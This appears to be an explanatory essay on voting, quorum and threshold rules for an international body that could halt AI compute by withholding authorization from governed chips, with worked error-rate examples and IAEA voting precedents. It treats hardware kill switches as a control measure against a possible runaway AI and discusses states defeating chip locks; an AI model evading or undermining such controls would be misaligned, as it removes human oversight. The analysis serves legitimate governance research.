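# Voting and quorum rules for a collective decision to halt global AI compute

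## The decision to withhold chip authorization

Training and running advanced AI models takes large amounts of computing power, or compute, most of it from specialized chips that companies install by the thousand in data centers. Governments that want some control over AI often start with these chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons: large training runs draw enough power for outsiders to detect them, states can refuse to sell a buyer advanced chips, and regulators can count the arithmetic operations that go into a model.

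Some researchers want to go beyond sales controls and build AI chips that work only while an international body permits it. The signed permission is an *authorization*, and the chips that depend on it are *governed chips*. Withholding authorization causes a *halt*, in which governed chips stop or run only a restricted set of tasks.

The founders of a body that could withhold chip authorization would have to decide how many members must agree, whether some votes count more than others, how many members must take part, whether restarting needs the same majority as stopping, and whether the chips keep running if the members reach no decision. No such body existed in September 2026, and the people who propose one have written far more about hardware than about voting rules.

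### Three signatures a week

In January 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, published a version of chip authorization with an unusually simple decision rule. Buterin's *d/acc* (2025) mostly argues for speeding up defensive technology, such as vaccines and secure software, without giving more power to central authorities. Critics worried about AI safety had told him that this would take too long, since human-level AI might be three years away and superintelligence another three. So he considered what regulation he would support if the risk were high and time were short.

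He first proposed legal liability for users, then for the companies that deploy and develop AI, and perhaps for the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks while doing catastrophic harm. He would turn to chips only if he became convinced that liability was not enough. Liability leaves a gap, because he thinks militaries are the most likely culprits in a superintelligence disaster, and lawsuits do not reach them.

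The fallback works like this:

1. Manufacturers fit a trusted chip into industrial-scale AI hardware, and leave consumer hardware alone.
2. Once a week, three major international bodies each issue a digital signature. At least one of the three must have no military affiliation.
3. The trusted chip checks for all three signatures. If it finds them, the hardware runs for another week. If even one is missing, it stops.
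4. The signatures name no particular device, so the same three unlock every machine in the world. The bodies have no practical way to keep one data center running while the others stand idle.

Buterin's proposal includes an option for the hardware to also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public ledger that nobody can edit without detection.

The aim is to be able to cut the world's available compute by roughly 90–99% for one to two years at a critical moment. This requires governed chips to supply at least 90% of the world's compute beforehand, because older chips and consumer hardware would keep running. A halt of that length must also last through 52 to 104 consecutive weekly signing dates. In normal times, the three bodies must provide a total of 156 signatures a year, and a single missing signature stops the chips, whether it was withheld on purpose or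 missed by accident.

Buterin lists several advantages. The world could slow down if near-superintelligent systems began doing things that risked catastrophe, and until then the switch would do developers little harm. By targeting only industrial hardware and accepting less than a total cut in compute, governments would avoid putting kill switches into laptops or coercing small countries. The weekly check-in is enough of a nuisance that consumers would resist having it extended to them. He also expects hardware control to remain effective, because AI quality has depended heavily on compute for several generations, so a tenfold to hundredfold cut could decide a fast contest between humans and a runaway system. Inspectors could verify the scheme with random checks, and the shared signature makes it hard to exempt anyone, including militaries.

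That last advantage affects the vote most. A body that could switch off single data centers would have to make many small decisions, each with an obvious loser and room for a deal. Buterin's three bodies make one decision that applies to everybody's industrial compute at once, so nobody is tempted to vote to shut off a rival's chips while keeping their own on. The stakes are still unequal. A country with few data centers gives up little in a halt, and a country that is losing the AI race might even welcome one.

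Buterin concedes that liability and the chip scheme "have holes" and can only buy time, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

Buterin also doesn't name the three signers, the bodies that would each hold one of the cryptographic keys, or describe how each would decide whether to sign. International bodies mostly decide by votes of their member states, so there are two layers of voting. Suppose each signer is a council of 15 states that signs when at least 8 vote yes. Eight states voting no in one council, with 18% of the 45 seats, can then halt the world's compute. But if 21 states want a halt and are spread evenly, seven to a council, all three councils sign and the chips keep running. Under the 3-of-3 rule, the way the states that want a halt are spread across the councils therefore matters more than how many there are.

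### What "3 of 3" means

A council of 15 states can illustrate the basic voting terms. A *threshold* is the number of members who must vote for or sign a decision for it to pass, written as k of n. A simple majority, if everyone votes, is 8 of 15. A *supermajority* is a higher threshold short of unanimity, such as two thirds (10 of 15) or three quarters (12 of 15). *Unanimity* requires all 15 to vote yes. *Consensus*, which usually involves no vote, requires only that nobody formally objects, so a reluctant member can let a proposal pass by staying silent. A *quorum* is the number of members who must take part for a decision to be valid. If the quorum is 10 and only 9 states attend, they cannot make a valid decision even if they all agree.

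In a *halting vote*, chips keep running unless enough members vote to stop them, while in a *renewal vote*, they stop unless enough members vote or sign to keep them running. Buterin's scheme is a renewal vote with a *default lapse*, meaning authorization expires on a set date unless the signers renew it.

A unanimity rule makes a halt easy, rather than hard, when signers vote on whether to continue. If three signers, A, B and C, must all sign for the chips to keep running, any one of them can cause a halt. For example, if A and B sign but C refuses, the chips stop, and C has halted the world's AI compute against the wishes of the other two.

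The general version takes one line of arithmetic. Under a k-of-n rule, authorization fails whenever k − 1 or fewer members sign. In that case at least n − (k − 1) members have not signed, so the smallest group that can prevent renewal has

n − k + 1

members. This is the *blocking group*. In the council of 15, a two-thirds rule for renewal (k = 10) gives a blocking group of 15 − 10 + 1 = 6. A simple majority (k = 8) gives a blocking group of 8, so stopping and continuing are equally hard. Unanimity gives a blocking group of 1.

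In a body of n members, the number needed to continue and the number needed to halt always add up to n + 1, so raising the first by two lowers the second by two. No threshold can make it hard both to keep dangerous chips running and to switch off safe ones. The names of voting rules can also mislead, because a rule's effect depends on whether members are voting to halt or to renew. With 15 states, unanimity makes a halt hardest to reach in a halting vote, since all 15 must agree to stop, but easiest in a renewal vote, since any one state can cause a halt by withholding its vote.

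The equivalence holds only if every member votes, because an absent member in effect votes to halt under the renewal rule and to continue under the halting rule. If renewal needs 10 of 15 votes and four members are absent, two refusals among the 11 present are enough to stop the chips. Under the matching halting rule, which needs 6 of 15 votes, six of those 11 would still have to vote for a halt.

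### Wrongful halts and missed halts

A body of this kind can impose a halt when continuing would have been safe (a *wrongful halt*) or fail to halt when continuing is dangerous (a *missed halt*). Buterin gives reasons to fear both. He regards technology and growth as so beneficial on balance that the harm from any delay is hard to overstate, but he also thinks a large cut in compute could decide whether a runaway AI wins.

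The signing threshold trades wrongful halts against missed halts. As an invented example, suppose three signers err independently, each with a 1% chance of mistakenly refusing in a safe week and a 20% chance of mistakenly signing in a dangerous one. Under the 3-of-3 rule, one mistaken refusal is enough to cause a wrongful halt, so the chance of one in a safe week is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. A missed halt requires all three to sign by mistake, so the chance of one in a dangerous week is 0.2³, or 0.8%. The same method works for other thresholds.

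| Signatures needed to continue | Who can halt | Chance of a wrongful halt in a safe week | Chance of a missed halt in a dangerous week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | any one signer | 3.0% | 0.8% |
| 2 of 3 | any two signers | 0.03% | 10.4% |
| 1 of 3 | only all three together | 0.0001% | 48.8% |

With a 3% chance of a wrongful halt each week, the 3-of-3 rule has a 79% chance of producing at least one over a year of safe weeks, against about 1.5% for 2 of 3. On these numbers, Buterin's rule is very good at stopping dangerous systems but would also stop safe ones in most years. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on how long a mistaken halt lasts, how much harm it does, and how much damage a dangerous system can do before the next signing date.

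The weakest assumption in the table is that the three bodies err independently. Bodies that read the same test reports, or answer to the same governments, will tend to be wrong together. If they always erred together, all three rules would have the same 1% chance of a wrongful halt and 20% chance of a missed one.

The test reports are shaky. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes testing AI models for dangerous capabilities as an immature science, and cites the UK government's AI institute, which accepts that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Signers would therefore be guessing to some degree. If they withheld authorization, they might never learn how well they had guessed, because nobody could run the model to show that it was harmless.

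### Voting rules in other proposals

Other designs for stopping AI development would stop different things from Buterin's, and most are vaguer about who decides. The plan by Petrie and colleagues, which Ansari summarizes, comes closest to stating a voting rule. Chips would need time-limited operating licenses approved by "all or a majority" of a defined set of governments. With 15 governments, one could stop the chips if all had to approve, but it would take eight to stop them if only a majority did.

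Ansari also describes proposals by Sastry and colleagues and by Belfield in which all the required parties must sign before a large training run can begin. One refusal is again enough, but it stops one project instead of chips worldwide, so a mistaken refusal does far less harm. However, the parties can choose which projects to block, which Buterin's shared signature prevents.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains draft articles under which states would ban AI systems that need more than 10²⁴ operations to develop and regulate those above 10²¹. The cap is a standing prohibition, so a halt requires no vote. The contested decisions would be whether to move or lift the cap. A future international agency would adjust it, and could lift the ban if the agency acquired "compelling evidence" that it can safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence.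 Member states would also review the cap, meeting in Geneva at least once a year.

Miotti sets no majority or quorum for either the agency or the conference, and does not say which prevails if they disagree. The treaty would enter into force 60 days after the second state ratifies it. With only two members, any threshold above one half would require both to agree, so each would have a veto until others joined.

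In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a Compute Pause Button that would block training runs above a compute threshold through limits built into chips, a registry that tracks the chips, and controls on their production and export. They suggest regularly convening an expert panel to revise the threshold as better algorithms let developers do more with less compute. They acknowledge that this does not explain how the panel would choose a new threshold, and they propose broad capability tests, so that the panel can adjust the threshold when a model matches earlier performance with less compute. The panel would still need a way to reach a decision when experts interpret the test results differently or disagree about how large a safety margin to add.

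Scholefield and colleagues would give the decision to a network of national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. If the institutes determine that a model poses an unacceptable risk, the states in the treaty must make sure that its development pauses. The proposal has no rule for how the institutes decide together or what happens when they disagree. It listed institutes or similar bodies in seven jurisdictions: the UK, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. The system would be very sensitive if any one of the seven could trigger a pause, but requiring all seven to agree would let a single institute block a pause to protect its own country's companies.

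The friendly-institute problem could arise in practice. Scholefield and colleagues expect some tests to need access and security clearance that only the home country's institute can get, so the other institutes would have to accept its results. Scholefield and colleagues also consider China essential to the treaty, but when they wrote, it had no official institute, only several organizations that together did similar work.

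Their wording also leaves the default unclear. In one sentence, the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but in the next, development pauses if they determine that it does. An institute that cannot tell whether the risk is unacceptable would stop the model under the first sentence and let it proceed under the second. Given the state of testing, this is likely to be common.

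### Hardware and politics in 2026

None of this can run on today's chips. Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. Off-switches inside chips and remote disablement are rated as requiring research and development, which means that they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Control by several signers is rated speculative. Nobody has built a prototype, and Ansari lists basic open questions about how to manage the keys, how to choose the signers and what should happen when one of them does not respond. The answer to that last question is a voting rule, because if a chip stops when a signer does not respond, silence counts as a vote to halt.

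Some of the parts already exist. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, carries keys that the manufacturer fuses into it and checks that its firmware has a valid signature. Nvidia built these features for customers who share machines in the cloud, but they do not protect a chip from physical attacks by its owner. Petrie's design for an off-switch scatters thousands of tiny circuits across the chip. Each counts down an allowance and disables its own patch of logic when the allowance runs out. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100. In another scheme, which Ansari takes from a RAND report, a chip drops to 1% of its normal performance when its license expires. Applied to every governed chip, this would cut their compute by 99% without turning any of them off completely.

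A government that loses the vote has a motive to break the authorization lock on its chips. Ansari thinks that a state laboratory could defeat the lock on individual chips but could not plausibly do so on thousands of them, and worries more about a hidden flaw inserted during design or manufacture. On this view, the realistic goal is hardware that leaves evidence of tampering for inspectors to find, since perfect resistance is out of reach.

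Time is a harder constraint. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that development would take 18 months to four years and that the new chips would need four more years to become sufficiently widespread. Work that began in April 2026, when Ansari's paper appeared, would finish between late 2031 and spring 2034. In January 2025, Buterin was asking what to do if superintelligence might be five years away. On these figures, the switch would arrive too late for the case that led him to propose it. The scheme also depends on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips, and Ansari expects that concentration to weaken.

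Ansari also rates remote disablement as speculative on political grounds, because many states would refuse to give a foreign authority that much leverage over them. Sharing the authority among several jurisdictions might ease this objection, but nobody had worked out such an arrangement in detail.

The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the most relevant diplomatic text of the autumn, proposes much less than a halt. It appeared on 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly, with 22 signatures from leaders of 20 states and the president of the European Commission. (Some press reports mistakenly said 22 countries.) The signatories ask UN members to "explore" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". They do not say what those states could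 decide, or by what vote.

The organizers chose not to ask for a slowdown or a halt in AI development, according to the Greek news site Infocom, which relayed a report by POLITICO. Alexander Stubb, the Finnish president, told POLITICO that he would personally like a UN agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but he left the form open so that distrust of the UN would not defeat the idea. He hopes that the United States and China will join. Neither has signed, and both have rejected calls to slow AI development for the sake of safety, according to Mesazhi's Albanian-language report *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global*.

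Japan, India, Britain, France and South Korea were also missing at the launch. South Korea's Samsung, Taiwan's TSMC and Intel in the United States make the world's most advanced processors. The Netherlands did sign, and its company ASML builds the lithography machines that leading chip factories depend on.

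## Simple majority and supermajority

If five of 15 governments can order a halt, a few nervous governments will sometimes stop safe chips, while a threshold of 12 means that four complacent governments can keep dangerous chips running.

An example with invented numbers shows how steep the trade is. Fifteen states have one vote each. When there is danger, each state has a 70% chance of recognizing it and voting to halt. When there is none, each still has a 20% chance of voting to halt by mistake. The states judge independently, so one state's error does not make another's more likely. If q is the chance that a single state votes to halt, the chance that exactly k of them do is

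C(15, k) × q^k × (1 − q)^(15 − k)

where C(15, k) is the number of ways to pick k states from 15. Adding up these chances from the threshold to 15 gives the chance of a halt. With q = 0.7, that is the chance of a halt when there is danger. With q = 0.2, it is the chance of a wrongful halt.

| Votes needed to halt | Halt when there is danger | Missed halt | Wrongful halt when there is none |
|---|---|---|---|
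| 5 of 15 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 16.4% |
| 6 of 15 | 99.6% | 0.4% | 6.1% |
| 8 of 15 | 95.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |
| 10 of 15 | 72.2% | 27.8% | about 0.01% |
| 12 of 15 | 29.7% | 70.3% | about 0.0001% |

A simple majority of 8 does well at both avoiding wrongful halts and catching real dangers. The council wrongly halts compute in about one in 240 votes held when there is no real danger, and it misses a twentieth of real dangers. Raising the threshold to two thirds cuts wrongful halts to about one in 8,800 such votes, but the council then misses more than a quarter of real dangers. If a halt requires 12 votes, it misses most of them.

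### The cost of each mistake

The best threshold depends on how likely danger was before anyone voted and on how much each mistake costs. Suppose the chance of danger is 5%, which is odds of 1 to 19. Bayes' rule gives the new odds after each vote. A vote to halt is 3.5 times as likely when there is danger as when there is none (0.7 ÷ 0.2), so it multiplies the odds of danger by 3.5. A vote to continue multiplies them by 0.375 (0.3 ÷ 0.8). After k votes to halt and 15 − k votes to continue, the odds of danger are

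(1/19) × 3.5^k × 0.375^(15 − k)

Let P be the probability that matches these odds, M the harm from a missed halt and W the harm from a wrongful one. The expected harm is P × M if the council continues and (1 − P) × W if it halts. The council should halt when continuing has the larger expected harm, which is when the odds P ÷ (1 − P) exceed W ÷ M.

| Votes to halt | Chance of danger after the vote |
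|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2% |
| 6 | 1.4% |
| 7 | 12% |
| 8 | 55% |
| 9 | 92% |
| 10 | 99.1% |

If a missed halt and a wrongful halt are equally harmful, the council should halt once danger is more likely than not, which takes 8 votes. If a missed halt is 100 times worse, a chance of danger just under 1% is enough to justify halting, which takes 6 votes. If a wrongful halt is 100 times worse, the chance of danger must exceed 99%, and 10 votes put it only slightly above that threshold.

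Switching one vote from continue to halt multiplies the odds of danger by about 9.3, so a hundredfold change in the relative harm of wrongful and missed halts moves the best threshold by only two votes. Founders who disagree widely about these harms could therefore still favor similar thresholds. A high threshold is best only if a wrongful halt is far worse than a missed one. With a 5% chance of danger, 10 of 15 is the best threshold only if a wrongful halt is between about 12 and 108 times as bad as a missed one. For 12 of 15, it must be at least 1,000 times as bad.

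A founder who asks for a supermajority to halt is assuming either that a wrongful halt is worse than missing a real danger, or that danger is very rare. If the two mistakes are equally bad, 10 of 15 votes is the right threshold when the chance of danger is between roughly 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 220.

For a switch meant to stop a runaway AI, a wrongful halt seems less serious than a failure to halt. A wrongful halt wastes money and delays useful work, but the members can end it (how easily depends on the threshold for resuming), while they may not be able to undo a catastrophe. The better argument for a supermajority is that a wrongful halt might destroy the council, because governments could leave or start breaking the locks, and there would then be no switch to use in the next real danger. Someone who expects that would count it among the harms of a wrongful halt, and might reasonably choose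 a threshold of 9 or 10 votes.

Frequent voting also favors a higher threshold. If the council votes every week on fresh evidence, a simple majority has about a 20% chance of producing at least one wrongful halt in a year of safe weeks, compared with 0.6% for a two-thirds rule. A lasting danger also gives the council several chances to detect it. Under the two-thirds rule, the chance of having missed it falls from 28% after one vote to 8% after two and 2% after three. Repeated voting helps only if the danger develops slowly enough to leave time for a third vote, and if the states do not repeat the same mistake each week.

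### Why groups judge better than their members

The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, explains why 15 states do much better than one. If voters judge independently and each is right more than half the time, a majority is right more often than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. In the example, one state catches danger 70% of the time, three states voting by simple majority catch it 78% of the time, and 15 catch it 95% of the time.

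The theorem also implies that if voters are right less than half the time, adding more of them makes the majority less likely to be right. Suppose a new kind of danger rarely shows up in tests, so that each state votes to halt only 40% of the time when it is present. A majority vote among 15 such states would catch it 21% of the time, about half as often as one state alone. Yet the votes still contain information, because states vote to halt twice as often when this danger is present as when nothing is wrong. If 5 votes were enough to halt, the council would catch it 78% of the time, with the same 16% risk of a wrongful halt as before. A low threshold therefore gives some protection against dangers that most members do not know how to recognize.

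A supermajority threshold that seems cautious in a small founding group can become unusable as more states join. If each state independently has a 70% chance of voting to halt when there is danger and a 20% chance when there is none, the share voting to halt settles near those figures as the council grows. With a threshold between the two, missed halts and needless halts both become rarer. With a threshold above 70%, missed halts become more likely. When the council grows from 15 states to 150, the chance that a halt passes when there is danger rises from 72% to about 84% under a two-thirds rule, but falls from 30% to less than 1% under a four-fifths rule.

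The calculation for 15 states is a simple case of a wider theory. Nitzan and Paroush's *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision* shows when a decision-maker should use a simple majority, follow the best expert, weight the votes or require a supermajority (also called a qualified majority), depending on the voters' competence and the decision-maker's own preferences and biases. *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 1997) derives the best rule in a more general framework, where a voter may be better at recognizing one kind of case than the other. The states in the example recognize safety 80% of the time and danger 70% of the time, so the best threshold is 7 of 15, rather than a simple majority of 8, when danger is as likely as safety and both mistakes are equally harmful. If some states also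 judged better than others, the best rule would give their votes more weight.

Even the best threshold loses information, because a yes-or-no vote does not record how sure each voter is. Counting votes is as good as pooling all the voters' evidence only if each voter's evidence can take just two values. If one state has found proof of danger and the other 14 have noticed nothing, the vote will be 14 to 1 against a halt. Members could avoid this by sharing their evidence first, or by reporting probabilities instead of votes, but a state would then have to reveal what it knows about its own companies or its rivals'. These results also assume that states vote on their own evidence whatever the threshold is, which strategic voters do not always do.

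### What states stand to lose

The jury theorem assumes that the question of whether to halt has a right answer. States will also have interests, so a government may oppose a halt it knows to be justified.

In 1969 the political scientist Douglas Rae argued that someone who doesn't know which side of future votes they will be on should choose a simple majority to get their way as often as possible. Michael Taylor supplied a proof the same year. If each of the 15 states is equally likely to want or oppose a halt, any given state gets its way in 60% of votes under a simple majority, 56% under a two-thirds rule and 51% under a four-fifths rule.

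The argument assumes that a state minds being forced into a halt exactly as much as being refused one. The threshold of 8 in the error model rests on the same assumption, and a state that thinks one outcome is far worse has no reason to accept the argument. The mathematician Kenneth May had already shown in 1952 that simple majority is the only rule for choosing between two options that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, never hurts an option when a voter moves toward it, and lets one extra vote break a tie. A two-thirds rule for a halt deliberately favors leaving the chips on, so it does not treat the options alike.

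In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock divided the costs of a voting rule into external costs and decision costs. External costs are what a member suffers when others make decisions against its wishes, and they fall as the threshold rises. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and they rise with the threshold because there are more members to win over and each holdout can bargain harder. In their view, the best threshold minimizes the sum of the two, and one half has no special status. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a self-described rough research note, quotes the law professors Eric Posner and Alan Sykes making the same point about international bodies, calling external costs "exploitation costs".

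This scheme fits a chip council badly in one respect, because raising the voting threshold does not always lower external costs. A state can be harmed by a halt that others impose on it, but also by a dangerous AI system in another country that the council has failed to stop. A higher threshold gives more protection against the first harm and less against the second. If a missed halt is the greater fear, external costs start to rise at a low threshold. Decision costs are also unusually high. If a halt needs 12 of 15 votes, any four states can hold out for trade concessions or an exemption, and the dangerous system keeps running during the negotiations.

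### Fifteen readers of one report

The 95% figure assumes that the 15 states make their mistakes independently, which is its weakest assumption. If only the developer's home country can run some of the tests, the other states will all rely on its report and could repeat the same mistake.

If all 15 states follow one evaluator's report, they do no better than a single voter, whatever the threshold. The vote is always 15 to 0, so an observer learns nothing from it that isn't already in the report.

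In a milder and more realistic version, each state has a 50% chance of adopting the report's conclusion and otherwise forms its own view. The council's record changes a great deal, but nobody could spot a problem by checking the states' individual records, because each state still votes to halt 70% of the time when there is danger and 20% of the time when there is none.

| Votes needed to halt | Halt when there is danger: independent states | Halt when there is danger: shared report | Wrongful halt: independent states | Wrongful halt: shared report |
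|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 15 | 99.9% | 89.4% | 16.4% | 20.8% |
| 8 of 15 | 95.0% | 73.4% | 0.4% | 15.7% |
| 10 of 15 | 72.2% | 69.2% | about 0.01% | 8.1% |
| 12 of 15 | 29.7% | 57.6% | about 0.0001% | 1.8% |

Under a simple majority, 15 states that rely on the same report half the time decide only slightly better than one state alone. A supermajority helps somewhat in this case, because it requires support beyond the states repeating the report, but no threshold does nearly as well as 8 votes did when the states were independent.

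The shared report also makes the best threshold depend much more on how bad each mistake is. With independent states and a 5% chance of danger, the best threshold was 8 when both mistakes were equally bad and 6 when a missed halt was 100 times worse. With the shared report, those thresholds become 13 and 3, so founders who weigh the mistakes differently would no longer choose similar thresholds.

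In this model, more votes to halt can mean less danger. Nine votes most likely mean that the report was alarming but few states agreed with it on their own evidence. Five votes most likely mean that the report was reassuring but several states saw something that worried them anyway. Five votes raise the odds of danger almost fivefold, while nine cut them by more than half. A council that only counts votes cannot use this information, because it would also need to know what each state based its vote on. A second, separate evaluator would probably help the council more than several extra members.

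### What international organizations use

Governments have chosen different voting rules for different intergovernmental organizations. Blake and Payton (2015), in *Balancing design objectives*, collected the founding voting rules of 266 such organizations created between 1944 and 2005. For each one, they looked at the rule for ordinary substantive decisions in its highest decision-making body. Forethought puts the shares in their data at about 45% majority voting, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted voting. The majority group includes supermajorities, but Blake and Payton report that most organizations in it use a simple majority.

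An organization's subject strongly affects its choice of voting rule. Blake and Payton estimate that a typical body with 15 founding members has about a 25% chance of adopting unanimity at the start, and that dealing with international security adds 48 percentage points, for a total of about 73%. The chance falls with size and is close to zero for typical bodies with more than 40 founders, which nearly always choose majority voting. Blake and Payton argue that large groups fear gridlock, while states want a veto where their core interests are at stake. The founders of a chip council would have both concerns.

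Organizations that vote by majority commonly use a simple majority for judgments and a supermajority for spending or coercion. Posner's *Voting rules in international organizations* lists courts, commissions and the UN General Assembly as users of simple majority, and the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the UN Security Council as users of supermajorities. The Security Council has 15 members and needs 9 votes for a decision. Leaving its vetoes aside, a 9-vote rule in the error model would catch danger 87% of the time and halt wrongly 0.08% of the time. Forethought notes that small countries asked for this threshold so that the great powers would always need some of their votes.

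Formal voting rules can be a poor guide to how organizations make decisions. Payton (2010), in *Consensus Procedures in International Organizations*, observes that the World Trade Organization could decide by simple majority but hardly ever votes, and that the UN General Assembly adopts roughly three quarters of its resolutions without a vote. Payton attributes this to states that push for consensus because they expect to lose a vote. At the UN negotiations on the law of the sea, developing countries were the majority and wanted simple majority voting. The industrial countries, which had the technology to mine the seabed, refused to negotiate on those terms. They secured a rule that required the conference to try for consensus first, and a two-thirds vote to declare that the attempt had failed. The few countries that make or own most advanced chips would be in a similar position on a council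 where each country has one vote, because they could easily be outvoted but could withhold cooperation that the others need.

States that accept being outvoted also tend to want the right to leave. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* reports that 41% of organizations that decide by unanimity have an exit clause in their founding texts, compared with 57% of those that use majority voting with one vote per state. Chip authorization makes leaving harder, because a state that quits the treaty still owns chips that need the council's signature. Unless the treaty provided a way to release those chips, a simple majority would bind members more tightly than it does in most existing bodies.

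### Five votes on Iran

The Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the closest working example of a security body that judges by simple majority. Its 35 member states decide, among other things, whether a country is meeting its obligations on nuclear material. Under the IAEA's Statute, each member has one vote. Most decisions, including a finding that a country has breached its obligations, need a majority of those "present and voting", while the budget needs two thirds.

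The table covers five of the resolutions against Iran that the Board has passed since June 2024. Votes cast exclude abstentions, the usual reading of "present and voting".

| Board decision on Iran | For | Against | Abstained | Yes share of votes cast | Yes share of 35 seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024, censure for failing to cooperate | 20 | 2 | 12 | 91% | 57% |
| June 2025, finding of non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 | 86% | 54% |
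| November 2025, demand for full compliance | 19 | 3 | 12 | 86% | 54% |
| June 2026, demand to declare enriched uranium | 21 | 3 | 10 | 88% | 60% |
| Later in 2026, referral to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 | 88% | 66% |

For these five resolutions, whether abstentions counted mattered more than whether the threshold was one half or two thirds. All five would have passed easily under a rule requiring two thirds of votes cast, but would have failed if the rule had required two thirds of the whole Board, which is 24 votes. The referral would have fallen one vote short.

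The finding of 12 June 2025 is the most relevant to a halting council because it settled a disputed question about danger. UN Geneva (2025) reported that the head of the agency had warned earlier that week that inspectors could not determine whether Iran's nuclear program was exclusively peaceful. The Board then had to decide how to interpret that uncertainty. The United States, Britain, France and Germany drafted the resolution, and China, Russia and Burkina Faso opposed it, according to diplomats quoted in SpaceWar's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025).

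The Board's resolution was the first formal finding of this kind against Iran in 20 years. Michigan Public's *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility* (2025) reports that Iran immediately responded by announcing another enrichment site "in a secure location". Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites the same month, though rumors of an Israeli attack were already circulating before the vote, so the resolution is unlikely to have been the only cause. Arms Control Today's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that Iran also retaliated after the Board's next decision, on 20 November 2025, by canceling an agreement on resuming inspections at the bombed sites.

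A simple majority allowed the Board to reach a decision over the objections of two nuclear powers, but the decision had no force of its own. Reporting the 2025 breach to the Security Council took a separate resolution, as The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council* explains, and the Board did not pass it until more than a year later. By then, inspectors had been without access to key sites since the war of June 2025, and Russia and China were expected to block any new sanctions, according to Gulf News' *Move seen as symbolic as Russia, China poised to block new sanctions*. A chip council's vote would take effect without action by a second body. That would avoid a year of delay, but governments may tolerate a simple majority on the Board partly because so little follows automatically from its votes.

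The votes also show that a real board can be far from 15 independent judges. Each time, the governors all had the same inspectors' reports, yet they split along the same lines. Britain, France and Germany sponsored all five resolutions with American support. Russia and China voted against all five, and were the only opponents of the first, the censure of June 2024, according to The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran*. Someone who knew only the countries' alliances could have predicted most of these votes. If states vote on AI danger in the same way, adding members from existing blocs will do little to improve the council's judgement.

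Oman Observer's *IAEA board passes resolution* (2026) reports that 21 of the board's 35 members voted for the June 2026 resolution on Iran and that Venezuela was not allowed to take part. In Iran Daily's *Iran vows to protect own rights against ‘flawed’ IAEA resolution*, the Iranian mission calls the resolution "political" and the vote "shaky". Iran's government would probably have rejected any result, but it could point to the 14 members that had not voted yes. A higher threshold would have weakened that complaint whenever a resolution passed, but it would also have stopped some resolutions from passing.

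The Board's Statute allows it to add, by simple majority, new categories of decision that require a two-thirds majority. If a chip council of 15 states copied that clause, eight of them could raise the threshold for a halt to 10 votes, even while the other seven were calling for a halt.

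## Unanimity, consensus and the veto

Requiring unanimity makes a halt less likely in a halting vote and more likely in a renewal vote. Suppose each member of a council of three has the error rates of the 15 states above, voting to halt 70% of the time when there is danger and 20% of the time when there is none. If all three must agree to halt, the chance of a halt is 0.7³ (34%) when there is danger and 0.2³ (0.8%) when there is none. If all three must agree to continue, as in Buterin's scheme, any one of them can cause a halt, and the chances rise to 1 − 0.3³ (97%) and 1 − 0.8³ (49%).

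| Rule | Halt when there is danger | Missed halt | Wrongful halt when there is none |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three must agree to halt | 34.3% | 65.7% | 0.8% |
| Any two can halt | 78.4% | 21.6% | 10.4% |
| Any one can halt | 97.3% | 2.7% | 48.8% |

With unanimity to halt, the council misses about two dangers in three. With unanimity to continue, it catches nearly all of them but stops safe chips in almost half of its votes, so a weekly renewal would fail about every second week. (Buterin's rule did much better in the first example because those signers refused by mistake only 1% of the time.)

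In a group of three signers, either requiring unanimity to halt or letting any one signer halt can be the best rule, depending on how much harm each mistake does. With a 5% chance of danger, requiring unanimity is best if a missed halt and a wrongful one do equal harm. Letting any two signers halt becomes best once a missed halt is about 4 times as bad as a wrongful one, and letting any one signer halt becomes best at about 39 times. Both unanimity and the single-signer rule work badly in larger groups. With 15 states, requiring all of them to agree stops a real danger 0.5% of the time, while letting any one of them halt stops chips 96.5% of the time when the chips are safe.

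### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why well-meaning groups go wrong when any member can act alone. Each agent in their model estimates the value of an action that would affect everybody, with a random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. Nobody is selfish or biased, but the agent with the highest estimate decides for the whole group, and that estimate is usually too high. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, starts from the parallel with auctions, where the winner may have paid too much, since every other bidder thought the item was worth less.

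If each of N agents has a chance p of wrongly judging a harmful action to be good, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If an action has a true value of −1 and agents estimate that value with errors that have a standard deviation of 1, a single agent will act by mistake 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent does so is about 50% with four agents and 93% with 15.

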